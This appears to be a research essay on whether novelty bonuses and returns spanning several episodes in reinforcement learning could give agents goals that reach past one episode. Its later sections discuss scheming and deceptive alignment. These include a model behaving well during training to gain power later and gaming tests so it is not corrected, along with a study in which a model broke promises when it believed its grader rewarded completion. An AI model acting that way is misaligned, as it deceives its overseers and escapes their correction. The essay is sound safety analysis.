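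If the two kinds of spell are equally long and the agent makes its usual move 95% of the time, it averages about −0.10 for cooperating and −0.41 for defecting. The agent mistakenly attributes the effect of its previous move to its current one, which favours cooperation.

In three of the five Q-learning runs that Krueger and colleagues show in detail, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, but it mostly cooperated in only 10 of all 30 runs. In those 10, the researchers had first given the agent an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and set its previous move to cooperation. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect. When it did learn to cooperate, it kept doing so through much longer runs of 50,000 steps.

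None of these agents needed a goal about the next step. Selection can make a policy give up reward now for more reward later even when the policy is a single probability, which cannot represent the future.

### Context swapping

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. With N learners and N copies, learner i plays in copy (i + t) mod N at step t. If it cooperates, the next learner to arrive in that copy gets the benefit, which raises a competitor's score and lowers the first learner's relative standing.

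In the dilemma, context swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level of the agents without population-based training. The exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also prevented mostly cooperative behaviour in every Q-learning run.

In a second test, the model made predictions instead of taking actions. At each step, it predicted two random numbers that both averaged 0, and its loss was the squared error. If its prediction for the second number was above 0.5, the first number would be exactly 0 on the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 therefore added about 0.25 to the expected loss on the current step but removed all of the first number's variance from the next step. With ordinary training, the model predicted close to 0. Population-based training often pushed the second prediction above 0.5,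 but context swapping largely prevented this.

Context swapping failed in a more complicated simulation of a news service, where a model learned to predict which of 10 types of article each of 10 types of user would click. Showing an article to one type of user increased their interest in similar articles, and users came back more often when the service matched their interests. A model could therefore become more accurate by changing its audience. Population-based training with 20 learners raised accuracy faster but also made users' interests drift faster and further.

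Adding context swapping did not noticeably reduce this drift. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable here because the copies of the simulation diverge, so a model that suits one audience may not suit another. Without population-based training, context swapping mainly made learning harder.

### Returns that cover several episodes

In meta-reinforcement learning, trainers deliberately reward agents for using one episode to do better in the next, whereas in the dilemma the trainers did not want agents to cooperate. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) defines a trial as a series of episodes in one environment, such as several attempts at the same maze. The agent's recurrent network keeps its internal memory from one episode to the next, and training maximises the discounted reward over the whole trial. At the end of the trial, the system clears the memory and draws a new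 environment.

Even when the environment resets completely between episodes, the agent keeps its memory, so an action can improve the next episode by giving the agent information. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that maximising reward over several episodes creates an implicit need to explore the current environment quickly, because the agent can use its findings in later episodes.

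Duan and colleagues tested this in small mazes with a reward of 1 for reaching a target and a penalty of 0.04 for each step. The maze and the target stayed the same for two episodes. In the best training run, the average length of successful paths fell from 52.4 steps in the first episode to 39.1 in the second, and the second path was no longer than the first in 91.7% of mazes. In mazes larger than any the agent had trained on, the average fell from 180.1 steps to 151.8. The agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched for it again.

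These agents had learned to use information from one episode in another, but they had not given up any reward to get it, because the quickest way to find the target was also the best way to earn reward in the first episode. A tougher test requires an agent to give up some reward in the first episode.

### When exploring costs reward

*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) includes several tests of this kind. In the simplest, the agent makes 100 pulls, each time choosing one of ten levers, or arms. The first arm always gives a reward of 0.5. Each of the other nine has its own average reward, which varies between trials around an overall average of 0, and individual pulls vary around the arm's own average. A good agent tries these other arms, losing about 0.5 per pull compared with the first arm, then returns to the best one. The best of the nine averages about 1.5 per pull,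 so searching should gain many times more reward than it gives up.

RL² was trained on a return that counted all 100 pulls, and its memory lasted throughout. Even so, in four of five training runs, it learned to pull only the first arm and earned exactly 50. It averaged 56.1 over all five runs, while Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm for this kind of problem, averaged 123.3.

Norman and Clune attribute the failure to the order in which the agent has to learn things. At the start of training, it can't yet use what it discovers, so it may find an excellent arm and not go back to it. Choosing arms at random earns a total reward of only about 5 in 100 pulls, so training teaches the agent to stay with the first arm. Once it has stopped trying the others, it can no longer learn to use a good one.

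RL² earned 117.9 when the first arm's reward was lowered to 0, so that trying other arms sacrificed no reward on average. It earned more in this version, even though the first arm gave less, because the smaller reward no longer discouraged exploration. This comparison is the strongest evidence because the algorithm and the other nine arms were the same in both versions.

Their second test is closer to exploring a game. The agent moves around a dark grid of 81 squares for nine steps per episode and sees only its own coordinates. Eight treasures and traps are hidden there, with values between −4 and 2, and they stay in the same places for all ten episodes of a trial. A first visit to one of them has an average value of −1. But a third of them are positive, with an average value of 1, so returning only to those n times gives a total of

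−1 + n/3

The first visit is therefore worthwhile only if the agent can return more than three times. In another version, all the values lie between 0 and 2, so exploring brings reward immediately. The table includes VariBAD, which learns an explicit estimate of which task it faces, and HyperX, which adds a novelty bonus to VariBAD.

| Method | Reward with costly exploration | Reward when exploring pays immediately |
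|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 2.0 | 11.1 |
| VariBAD | 0.2 | 9.6 |
| RL² | 0.2 | 7.2 |
| HyperX | −0.2 | 7.5 |

When exploring meant losing reward at first, RL² and VariBAD learned to stay almost still. The problem remained when Norman and Clune reduced the worst trap's penalty to about −2.8, so that just over one return visit would make up for the reward lost by exploring. In that setting, First-Explore scored 4.4, while the other three methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

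In the third test, the agent had to navigate a maze with three possible goals, each with a 30% chance of giving 1 and a 70% chance of giving −1. The agent could collect from one goal per episode, for four episodes. A first visit gives −0.4 on average, but returning in the other three episodes if the goal is good adds an average of 0.9, for a net gain of 0.5. RL² and VariBAD learned to turn on the spot in all five runs and scored exactly 0. First-Explore scored 0.47, and the best possible average is at most 0.64.

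First-Explore avoids the trap by training two policies. The exploit policy learns to get a high return within an episode, using information from earlier exploration. The explore policy learns to produce episodes that help the exploit policy do better than before, regardless of the reward earned while exploring. After training, the system tries different numbers of exploratory episodes and keeps the number that gives the highest total reward. In the bandit problem, First-Explore earned close to nothing for about ten pulls and then close to the maximum, for a total of 127.7.

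So reinforcement learning can train a policy entirely on what happens in a later episode. But neither policy in First-Explore learns to weigh reward now against reward later. The explore policy ignores the reward in its own episode, while the exploit policy ignores later episodes, and the system makes the trade-off by choosing when to switch between them. The explore policy is also credited only for the next exploit episode. Norman and Clune warn that the explore policy could be unsafe outside simulation, because penalties for dangerous actions would barely affect it.

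These failures may not be general. Norman and Clune designed the tasks to expose them, and First-Explore also did better in the versions that required no sacrifice. But Norman and Clune also point to AdA, a much larger meta-reinforcement learning agent from DeepMind, whose developers noted that it always maximised reward in the current episode. They did not test whether AdA could learn to do otherwise.

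### A novelty bonus over several episodes

HyperX comes closest to combining a novelty bonus, carry-over and a return that continues past the reset. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues, 2020) introduces it for tasks where reward is too sparse for an agent to learn how to explore. The bonus uses random network distillation, but both networks receive the agent's estimate of its task as well as its state in the environment. The same square can therefore earn a high bonus again once the agent learns something that changes this estimate.

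The novelty memory lasts for all of training, while the task estimate lasts for one trial. Training adds the bonus to the return for the whole trial, so an action can get credit for novelty in a later episode with the same task. A second bonus rewards the agent for reaching situations that its model of the task predicts badly. Zintgraf and colleagues gradually reduce the weight on both bonuses so that the final policy pursues only the task reward.

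In Norman and Clune's dark grid, HyperX moved more than RL² and VariBAD, but mostly to squares it had already visited. It did not learn to return reliably to the treasures it found. As the weight on the bonuses fell, it moved less and less. The pattern was the same when they made training ten times longer or shorter.

This result gives little evidence about whether agents will give up novelty now for novelty later. The traps discouraged exploration while the bonus encouraged it, so an agent that stayed still was giving up novelty to avoid a penalty. A clean test would need to make agents choose between novelty now and novelty later.

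### Language models with three attempts

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied returns over several episodes to a language model. Their method, LaMer, gives the model up to three attempts at the same task, all from the same starting position. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next one. The reflection and the record of the attempt then become part of the input for the next attempt. For an action at step t of attempt n, the return is

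G_t^(n) = g_t^(n) + γ_traj · g_0^(n+1) + γ_traj² · g_0^(n+2) + …

Here g_t^(n) is the ordinary return from that step to the end of the attempt, g_0^(n+1) is the return from the start of the next attempt, and γ_traj is a separate discount factor applied once per attempt. Jiang and colleagues set γ_traj to 0.6. An action in the first attempt therefore gets credit for all of the return from the rest of that attempt, 60% of the return from the second and 36% from the third. These weights don't depend on how many steps an attempt takes. With an ordinary discount of 0.99 per step, the weight would fall to 60% after 51 steps.

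They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model with about 4 billion parameters, on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the game MineSweeper and a simulated online shop called Webshop. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts after training with LaMer and with GiGPO, the best of the ordinary reinforcement learning methods they tried.

| Task | Method | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
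|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

After three attempts, LaMer was ahead by about 12 percentage points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. The paper's abstract gives the gains as 11, 14 and 19 points, which swaps the figures for MineSweeper and Webshop.

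On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse than GiGPO on the first attempt. It may have given up early success for information. In MineSweeper, a model that opens a risky square may lose but learn where a mine is. If a success is worth 1 and we ignore discounting within attempts, LaMer's MineSweeper results have a discounted value of 0.60, compared with 0.54 for GiGPO. The lower first score is therefore consistent with training to maximize discounted return across attempts.

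There is a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference. To keep the amount of data equal, Jiang and colleagues sampled 24 separate attempts per task for ordinary training, but 8 trials of up to three attempts each for LaMer, so LaMer had only a third as many first attempts to learn from. An experiment that matched the number of first attempts would help separate the two explanations.

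A trial also ends at the first success. The model may accept a lower chance of succeeding early, but it never has to give up a guaranteed reward. If it can solve the task now, it should, because a success on the next attempt is worth only 60% as much. The prisoner's dilemma is more demanding, because cooperating always means giving up 0.5 that the agent could have had immediately.

The reflections are better evidence that a model can be trained on reward that arrives after a reset. Writing a reflection earns nothing in the attempt that just ended, and Jiang and colleagues train the model to write them using the reward from the next attempt. When the model received only its reflections from earlier attempts, it solved 56.4% of Sokoban tasks, compared with 34.8% when it received only the record of its actions. The gap was 11 points on MineSweeper and 3.5 on Webshop. These comparisons measure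 how useful the reflections are, but not how much the later reward improved them, since even a model without this training can write a useful note.

Jiang and colleagues also varied the discount factor between attempts. Of the values they tried, 0.6 gave the best results on Sokoban and Webshop, and 0.9 on MineSweeper. They interpret this as a balance between solving the task quickly and exploring for later attempts. Giving more credit for later attempts therefore does not always improve results, even when the score counts success on any of the three attempts.

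The training also helped the model with kinds of task it hadn't seen. Jiang and colleagues held out two kinds of task in a text-based simulation of household chores. The model trained with LaMer solved 81.0% of one kind and 50.2% of the other, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. But the model still applied its strategy within a trial of the same form as those in training, and nothing it did could affect its reward in a later trial.

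### A direct test with novelty bonuses

Researchers could turn the prisoner's dilemma into a test of novelty rewards by rewarding the agent with new images. In each short episode, the agent presses one of two buttons. The first immediately shows it one new image. The second shows it a familiar image but adds two new images to the start of the next episode. With a count-based bonus, each new image earns a reward of 1 and the familiar one earns almost nothing. The supply of new images never runs out, so the reward for each button stays the same throughout training.

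Pressing the second button gives up 1 unit of reward now for 2 later, the same ratio as in the dilemma. As with the door that stays open, waiting is the better choice for delays of up to 68 steps at a discount factor of 0.99. The experiment would then vary the return and the carry-over separately. In conditions without carry-over, the extra images would appear in a random half of episodes, regardless of which button the agent had pressed. The best choice in each condition is as follows.

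| Condition | Return stops at the reset | Return continues past the reset |
|---|---|---|
| The choice affects the next episode | New image now | Two new images later |
| The choice does not affect the next episode | New image now | New image now |

If agents learned to wait only in the top right condition, they would be responding to a novelty reward that crosses the reset. If they also waited in the top left condition, some other part of training would be giving them credit for the next episode, as population-based training did in the dilemma. The main experiment should therefore not copy weights between learners or keep only the best-scoring runs.

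If agents did not learn to wait in any condition, several causes would be possible, and different versions of the experiment could help separate them. One version should show the agent whether extra images are coming, so that its value estimate can reflect them immediately, and another should hide this. A version that gives points instead of novelty bonuses, with the same amounts and delays, would test whether the difficulty is specific to novelty. If the agent gives up nothing by waiting in another version, any remaining preference for the first button must have a different cause than the lost reward.

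The extra images appear without any effort from the agent, which removes the obstacle that Norman and Clune found. A harder version could require the agent to find its way to them. Early in training it would often fail, so waiting would appear to reduce its reward, and it might stop waiting before it learned how to collect the images.

Random network distillation should come last, because its bonus is harder to control. If new images resemble earlier ones, the predictor may already be accurate on them, which would reduce the value of waiting. Parallel copies of the experiment would also need separate images, or one agent could use up the novelty that another was waiting for.

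Finally, researchers could train separate agents with delays of 40 and 100 steps, one on each side of the 68-step limit. Agents that respond to the return should learn to wait 40 steps but not 100. If they also learned to wait 100 steps, they would be giving up more reward than they get back.

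## Does novelty-seeking behaviour survive when the bonus is removed?

Novelty bonuses stop when training ends. In random network distillation, for example, the policy receives recent screens as input but never the predictor's error, so the finished agent can run without the predictor. Any novelty-seeking behaviour that remains must come from what the policy learned during training.

A reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the policy, whereas a goal is an outcome that the policy steers towards in varied circumstances, by different routes if necessary. *Two notions of a goal*, a LessWrong essay, points out that once training stops, an agent continues to act on the targets it has learned, but reward no longer changes them.

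### Two explanations for exploration

Suppose a corridor ends in two doors, and the bonus for going through a door is 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to it so far. The left door has had 100 visits and gives 0.1, while the right door has had four and gives 0.5, so training shifts the policy to the right. Once the right door is familiar too, training shifts the policy elsewhere. Over the whole run, the agent seems to be searching for new places. But if the trainer freezes the policy while it favours the right door, the agent will keep going right, however many times it has been there.

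The habit explanation is that the policy only learned actions that led to places that were new at the time, and further training replaced those actions as the bonus faded. The novelty-seeking explanation is that the policy learned to recognise what is new and go towards it. This requires its input or internal state to differ between new and familiar things. A policy with a memory could track what it has seen in the current episode, but one without a memory could at most respond to things that look unlike its training data.

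| Test after training | Habits | Novelty-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| New building with familiar kinds of doors and keys | Explores well | Explores well |
| New environment where the old actions achieve nothing | Explores poorly | Still looks for a way to explore |
| Familiar door beside an unfamiliar object | Goes to the door | Goes to the object |
| Place the agent has just searched | Searches it again | Moves on, if it can remember |

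The first row matters for interpreting experiments because a habit can be as general as "open doors". An agent with that habit will explore many buildings it has never seen, so success in a new environment does not by itself show that the agent seeks novelty.

### Behaviours that appear and disappear

In *Is Curiosity All You Need?* (2021), Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm and a simulated humanoid on curiosity alone for 100,000 episodes each. The reward was higher when a network was worse at predicting the result of an action. The arm had two cubes to play with, and in one example run its behaviour changed as follows.

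| Episodes so far | What the arm did |
|---|---|
| About 15,000 | Began to prefer the red cube and to lift it for sustained periods |
| About 25,000 | Picked up a cube reliably without pushing it up a sloping wall |
| About 40,000 | Carried cubes outside the workspace |
| About 70,000 | Balanced cubes on their edges and corners |
| About 80,000 | Began moving both cubes at once |

The humanoid learned to balance, walk and sit down, then went back to walking. In both cases the changing reward replaced behaviours the robot had already mastered.

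Groth and colleagues also saved a copy of the policy every 100 episodes and gave five frozen copies to a new policy learning to lift the red cube. Copies from episodes 10,000 to 30,000 sped up its learning by about as much as a set of hand-designed extra rewards did. So the behaviour outlasted the bonus in the frozen copies, but not in the policy that continued to train.

The frozen copies' behaviour fits the habit explanation. The policy's input described the current state of the arm and cubes, and the network had no memory of earlier steps. It had no information about whether it had already lifted the cube in that episode, so a copy that lifted the cube would do so again from the same position.

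In that run, the bonus changed but was never removed. The HyperX agents in Norman and Clune's dark grid gradually lost their bonus during training and moved less and less, but the traps there also discouraged exploration.

### Exploring an unfamiliar environment

In *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021) tested exploration policies in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with doors, keys, balls and boxes. They trained agents on novelty bonuses alone, switching between three environments. They then ran the policies for 100 episodes in each of ten environments, most of them new, without any bonus or further training. They repeated this with seven random seeds.

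The policies had a memory of recent observations but no access to the counts that determined the bonus. The results depended heavily on the type of bonus:

- Policies trained with random network distillation or two other prediction-based bonuses did little better than random ones.
- Policies trained on a bonus of 1/√n for each state did well mainly in environments they had trained in.
- Policies trained with the researchers' own method, Change-Based Exploration Transfer (C-BET), reached goals and handled objects in all ten environments.

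C-BET's bonus is 1/(N_s + N_c), where N_s is the count for the new state and N_c is the count for the change that the action made to the surroundings. The bonus is 0.5 if both counts are 1, but 0.01 if the state has a count of 1 and the change has a count of 99. Picking up a key, which is a rarer change, therefore earns a larger bonus than taking another step, even into a new square. Averaged over three choices of training environment, C-BET's policies solved 33.6% of tasks in the ten environments, compared with about 28% for a bonus based only on states and 18% for one based only on changes.

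In a second test, agents trained in one home in a visually realistic simulator and then explored seven scenes they had never seen. C-BET's policies visited more than twice as many positions as any other method's policies. In many of the scenes, the other methods' policies did worse than random movement.

These results show that exploratory behaviour can survive without a bonus and work in unfamiliar surroundings, but the actions often look like habits. One bonus in MiniGrid rewarded rare changes in the agent's view. Turning always changed the view, whereas moving forward could fail. In new environments, policies trained on this bonus spent 70% of their actions turning left or right. Four turns in the same direction bring back the original view, so an agent looking for new views would have had little reason to turn so often.

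Another experiment used a ball that changed colour at random whenever the agent chose the "drop" action. With a state-count bonus, the share of "drop" actions rose from 5.6% to 22.2%, and the agents' success in the ten test environments rose from 9.7% to 17.9%. As a side effect, the agents spent far less time opening and closing doors and more time moving forward, and Parisi and colleagues attribute the higher success to this. A policy can therefore explore better because its habits happen to suit the new environment, without becoming better at recognising novelty.

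### When the bonus fades before training ends

A bonus that counts visits over a whole run eventually shrinks towards zero. Parisi and colleagues argue that this is harmless when there is also a task reward, but not when the bonus is the only reward, because every policy is equally good once all rewards are zero. C-BET prevents the bonus from vanishing by clearing the counts with probability 0.001 at each step, about once every 1,000 steps. Training episodes lasted at most 640 steps, so the counts often carried over from one episode to the next.

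To test the effect of clearing the counts, the researchers trained agents in a series of connected rooms and then ran them in the ten environments. The last column shows how evenly the agents chose among the seven actions, where 1 means completely random.

| Bonus | Counts cleared? | Tasks solved | Randomness of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-BET | At random times | 11.4% | 0.75 |
| C-BET | Never | 1.7% | 0.99 |
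| State counts | At random times | 9.7% | 0.86 |
| State counts | Never | 5.9% | 0.98 |

With a permanent memory, the agents ended training almost as they had begun, choosing actions nearly at random. Training also included a small incentive to vary actions, which probably erased the earlier habits once the bonus was gone. The most persistent memory therefore left the least exploration behind, which matters for novelty rewards that span episodes. But the rooms offered little variety. In a richer environment the bonus would last longer, and a policy might have time to learn something more general.

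Clearing the counts at every reset would bring back the weakness of episodic bonuses. If one route leads to a dead end and another to a loop of two rooms, the agent earns more from the loop in every episode and never visits the dead end. Keeping the counts across episodes avoids this, but a policy that doesn't receive them as input cannot determine when to switch routes. For this reason, Parisi and colleagues say the best exploration policy needs some randomness.

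The agents that Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained with the count table as an input are an exception, because they could head for squares the table marked as unvisited. Their behaviour is better evidence of novelty-seeking, but it depends on someone supplying the table.

### Language models after an exploration bonus

The closest recent test on language models separates the model that explores from the model that the trainer keeps. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) first train an "explorer" on maths problems with a bonus from random network distillation. Only correct answers earn the bonus, since the model could otherwise raise its reward by writing novel nonsense. For up to 500 problems, the researchers then keep the explorer's shortest correct solution. A "student" model learns to imitate these solutions and then trains on correctness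 alone, so it never receives a novelty bonus.

Two measures were used to assess how varied the models' solutions were on problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. The first is the number of distinct approaches divided by the number of responses. The second is the share of short phrases that are distinct, which can rise even when a model only rewords the same solution. The base model was Qwen3-1.7B, which has about 1.7 billion parameters.

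| Model | Approaches per response | Share of distinct phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.100 | 0.311 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.096 | 0.308 |
| Student after one round | 0.120 | 0.357 |
| Student after several rounds | 0.143 | 0.339 |

The final student used about one distinct approach for every seven responses, compared with one for every ten after ordinary training. Variety of wording did not last as well. After one round, the share of distinct phrases was 0.422 for the explorer and 0.357 for the student. When the researchers quadrupled the weight on the bonus, the explorer's share rose to 0.550, but the student's fell to 0.283, below the base model's.

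Some of the explorer's variety can reach another model through examples and remain after training that rewards only correctness. This differs from removing the bonus from one model and continuing to train it. Selecting short, correct solutions also removes much of what the explorer learned. Variety doesn't require a goal of novelty either, because a model that picks at random among several approaches will produce varied solutions without tracking which ones it has already used.

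Some novelty bonuses for language models reinforce a fixed habit. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a bonus for correct answers whose reasoning is improbable under a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Because the copy never changes, the model can keep earning the bonus with the same unusual style of reasoning whenever other correct answers to the question are more conventional.

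### Turner's argument

The experiments do not establish what a policy is aiming for when it explores. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that we should not assume it is aiming for reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward when it can either get the reward or complete the task, but not both.

His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The button strengthens whatever in the robot's network led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot was not thinking about the button, so training did not strengthen any tendency to seek it. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it still has no reason to press it, and may have a reason not to, because pressing it could make the robot care less about rubbish.

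In reply to the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also favours agents that seek red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, but humans mostly pursue other things.

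The argument applies directly to a novelty bonus. When an agent in Montezuma's Revenge earns a bonus for entering an unfamiliar room, training strengthens whatever led it there, perhaps a response to ladders or doors. An agent that cared about the bonus itself would prefer a higher prediction error to a new room, and might tamper with the predictor to get one. The agent doesn't learn to do that from its ordinary experience.

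Novelty differs from rubbish in that any particular room stops being new, whereas rubbish can earn the same reward every time. A habit tied to one room therefore loses its reward, while a general response to unfamiliar things would keep earning it. This is some reason to expect training to favour novelty-seeking over narrow habits, provided that the policy can detect what is unfamiliar and that training is varied enough. Otherwise, the algorithm can replace one habit with another, as it seems to have done with the robot arm.

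### The reply that models can learn to pursue reward

Turner limits his argument to algorithms such as PPO, which adjust a policy without planning ahead. The LessWrong question *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A planning agent is the clearest case. Groth and colleagues mention systems that use a learned model of the world to seek out places where they expect large prediction errors. Such an agent pursues novelty, but only while its planner keeps an estimate of those errors.

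A more important objection for language models is that they already know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins. They may therefore already have thoughts about reward, which training can strengthen. Turner accepts this in a later essay, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that standard training will not produce it spontaneously. He also distinguishes reward optimisation from finding unintended ways to pass a test, such as writing the expected answers into a program.

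Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues provide evidence for the reply in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They trained two copies of a model on separate sets of invented documents, which made opposite claims about what its grader rewards, then compared the copies' behaviour. In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking a promise. A late version of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

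The late version's behaviour clearly depended on its beliefs about the grader, and more so as training progressed. This is weaker than Turner's reward optimisation, because the model did not have to choose reward over completing the task. The grader's approval might also have been a means to some further goal. How far into the future such a model cares about reward is a separate question.

The method used by Højmark and colleagues suggests how a capable model might respond to a novelty bonus, though they did not test one. If the model explored because it believed the grader rewarded unusual answers, it should return to ordinary answers once it believed the bonus had ended. A model with exploratory habits, or with a goal of finding new things, would continue to explore. Continued novelty-seeking after the model believed the bonus had ended would therefore be evidence against the idea that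 it was pursuing reward.

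## Is this the beyond-episode goal that scheming arguments need?

Continuing to look for new things after its bonus ended would not by itself make a model a schemer. Carlsmith sets three requirements for scheming. The model must understand that it is in training and how the training works (situational awareness), have a beyond-episode goal, and aim for reward in training as part of a strategy for gaining power.

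An agent that sees only the last few screens of a video game cannot meet the first requirement, so the worry concerns more capable models. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, situationally aware model that is somewhat more capable than humans and was trained with standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks. That figure covers all three requirements together and is not specific to novelty rewards.

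In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues proposed a related condition for deceptive alignment, another name for much the same behaviour as scheming. The system's objective must extend across parameter updates, so that it covers what happens after training next changes the system's weights. An objective can meet this condition without extending beyond one episode. In the standard set-up for random network distillation, the policy changes after every 128 steps and a game can last 4,500, so about 35 updates can fall within one game. An agent that wanted only to finish its current game would therefore meet the condition, but its objective would end with the game, so it would have no use for power gained after training.

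### Two routes to a long-range goal

Carlsmith describes two ways a beyond-episode goal could arise. In the first, the goal arises independently of scheming. Trainers reward a model for collecting gold coins in each episode, and it learns to want coins over all time. The model earns as much reward with this goal as with the intended one while it does not know that other episodes exist, or rarely has a chance to trade coins now for coins later. Once it understands its training, it concludes that it will get the most coins by behaving well until its trainers can no longer change it.

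The goal could also form after the model understands its training. In Carlsmith's example, an AI scientist's goals keep shifting until it wants to understand as much about the universe as it can, which is close to a novelty drive. It sees a reason to play along with its trainers only once it has this goal.

In the second route, the goal arises because it leads to scheming. Carlsmith again uses curiosity as his example. Trainers want an AI that helps with science, but the model has learned to follow its own curiosity within each episode, so it gets somewhat less reward. Training could raise the reward by correcting the goal. It could also raise it by removing the time limit on the curiosity, because the model would then behave well now to satisfy its curiosity later.

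Carlsmith doubts that training would easily produce the second change. Gradient descent adjusts the model's weights in tiny steps, each of which has to improve the reward. Making the curiosity last slightly longer gives the model no reason to scheme if it still expects its trainers to modify it within that time. He compares the model to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. No tiny change to the strength of the man's synapses seems likely to make him care mainly about the distant future. But Carlsmith does not rule out this route, because intuitions about what small changes can produce are unreliable in a system with so many adjustable parts.

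A novelty return that spans episodes could help produce a beyond-episode goal by either route. It might teach a general goal of finding new things, which could then lose its time limit. Or it might partly extend the goal's time horizon by rewarding curiosity about the next few episodes, leaving gradient descent with a smaller change to make. Nobody has tested either possibility.

Such a return would also interfere with a defence that trainers can use before a model has situational awareness: offering it a choice between coins on this episode and more coins afterwards, then training it not to wait. Carlsmith sees this defence as a reason for optimism about the first route. But if the return includes the next episode, the trainers are already rewarding the model for waiting whenever the later coins are worth more than the immediate ones after discounting. The test would be informative only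 if the later coins fell outside the period the return covers. Once the model understands its training, even that test becomes unreliable, because a schemer might turn down the later coins to avoid being changed.

### What the definitions settle

In Carlsmith's example, an agent can take a reward of 1 today or give a reward of 10 to tomorrow's agent. If the return extends to tomorrow and weights that day's reward by w, giving is worth 10w, so it is better than taking whenever w is above 0.1. At a weight of 0.9, giving is worth 9, and training should favour it strongly.

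An agent that learned to give under this return would not have a beyond-episode goal. The updates respond to tomorrow's reward, so tomorrow falls inside the incentivized episode, which the trainer has made longer. If the gift instead arrived after 100 days, its weight would drop to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, making the gift worth about 0.0003, so training would favour keeping the 1. An agent that still gave would be pursuing something that the return does not reward.

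The same holds for novelty in the next game. If a cross-episode novelty return produces a beyond-episode goal, that goal must come from how the model generalises.

Even so, a long incentivized episode can make a model dangerous without making it a schemer. Carlsmith notes that a model trained on month-long episodes to seek reward would have an incentive to help seize control of the reward process if this paid off within the month. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay on models that seek reward or influence, makes a similar point. A model that receives its reward after building one training environment has little time to take over before then, while a model that regards its entire deployment as one episode has far more.

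A comment under Carlsmith's post argues that the idea of an incentivized episode is confused. The commenter says the definition can be used to identify which events cause updates, but not which goals the updates favour, and that "incentivizing episode" would be a better name. In the commenter's example, trainers have superb tools for reading a model's internal workings, and reward the model for signs that it cares about events after a certain date. Those events don't affect any update, but the training still pushes the model to care about them. The commenter compares this to keeping a number small, which also keeps its square small, regardless of which one was the target.

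Carlsmith grants part of this in his post. A longer-range goal might earn more reward than a shorter one, for example because it is simpler and leaves the model more capacity for the task. He accepts that it is then natural to describe training as pushing the model directly towards the longer goal. He would still call the goal beyond-episode, because it concerns events later than those the updates respond to, and he admits that a precise definition is hard to give.

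So the two agree that training can favour goals that extend beyond the outcomes its updates respond to, though the commenter is unsure how often this happens. The objection defeats the quick argument that no update responds to novelty after the return has ended, so novelty rewards cannot train agents to care about it. If agents that find a lot of novelty within the return also tend to care about novelty afterwards, training will select both traits together.

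Bootstrapping causes more trouble for the definition. Because the definition leaves out forecasts of reward, on a strict reading the incentivized episode in random network distillation might last no more than the 128 steps of real experience behind each update. A policy that prepared for a bonus 300 steps away would then have a beyond-episode goal, though it would be planning only 20 seconds ahead in a video game. For scheming, it is more useful to ask how far into the future an action gets credit for rewards, whether actual or estimated.

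### How far would the goal have to reach?

A goal gives a model a reason to scheme only if it covers the time when the model expects to have power. If training continues for another 30 days and an opportunity comes only after that, a model that cares only about the coming week has nothing to gain by waiting. How far ahead a model cares also separates schemers from what Redwood Research calls influence-seekers, which want to shape how the AI behaves in deployment and care about the future only while trainers are still selecting among possible behaviours. Caring about influence decades later would be more typical of a schemer.

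Novelty returns in video games span far shorter periods. For an agent that acts 15 times a second, the table gives the discount factor at which a reward keeps 1% of its value after each delay.

| Delay | Number of actions | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4,500 | 0.999 |
| 1 day | 1.3 million | 0.9999964 |
| 30 days | 39 million | 0.99999988 |

The first row gives the highest discount factor that Burda and colleagues tried. Wan and colleagues found that algorithms tend to learn badly as the discount factor approaches 1, so trainers could not simply choose a value from the other rows.

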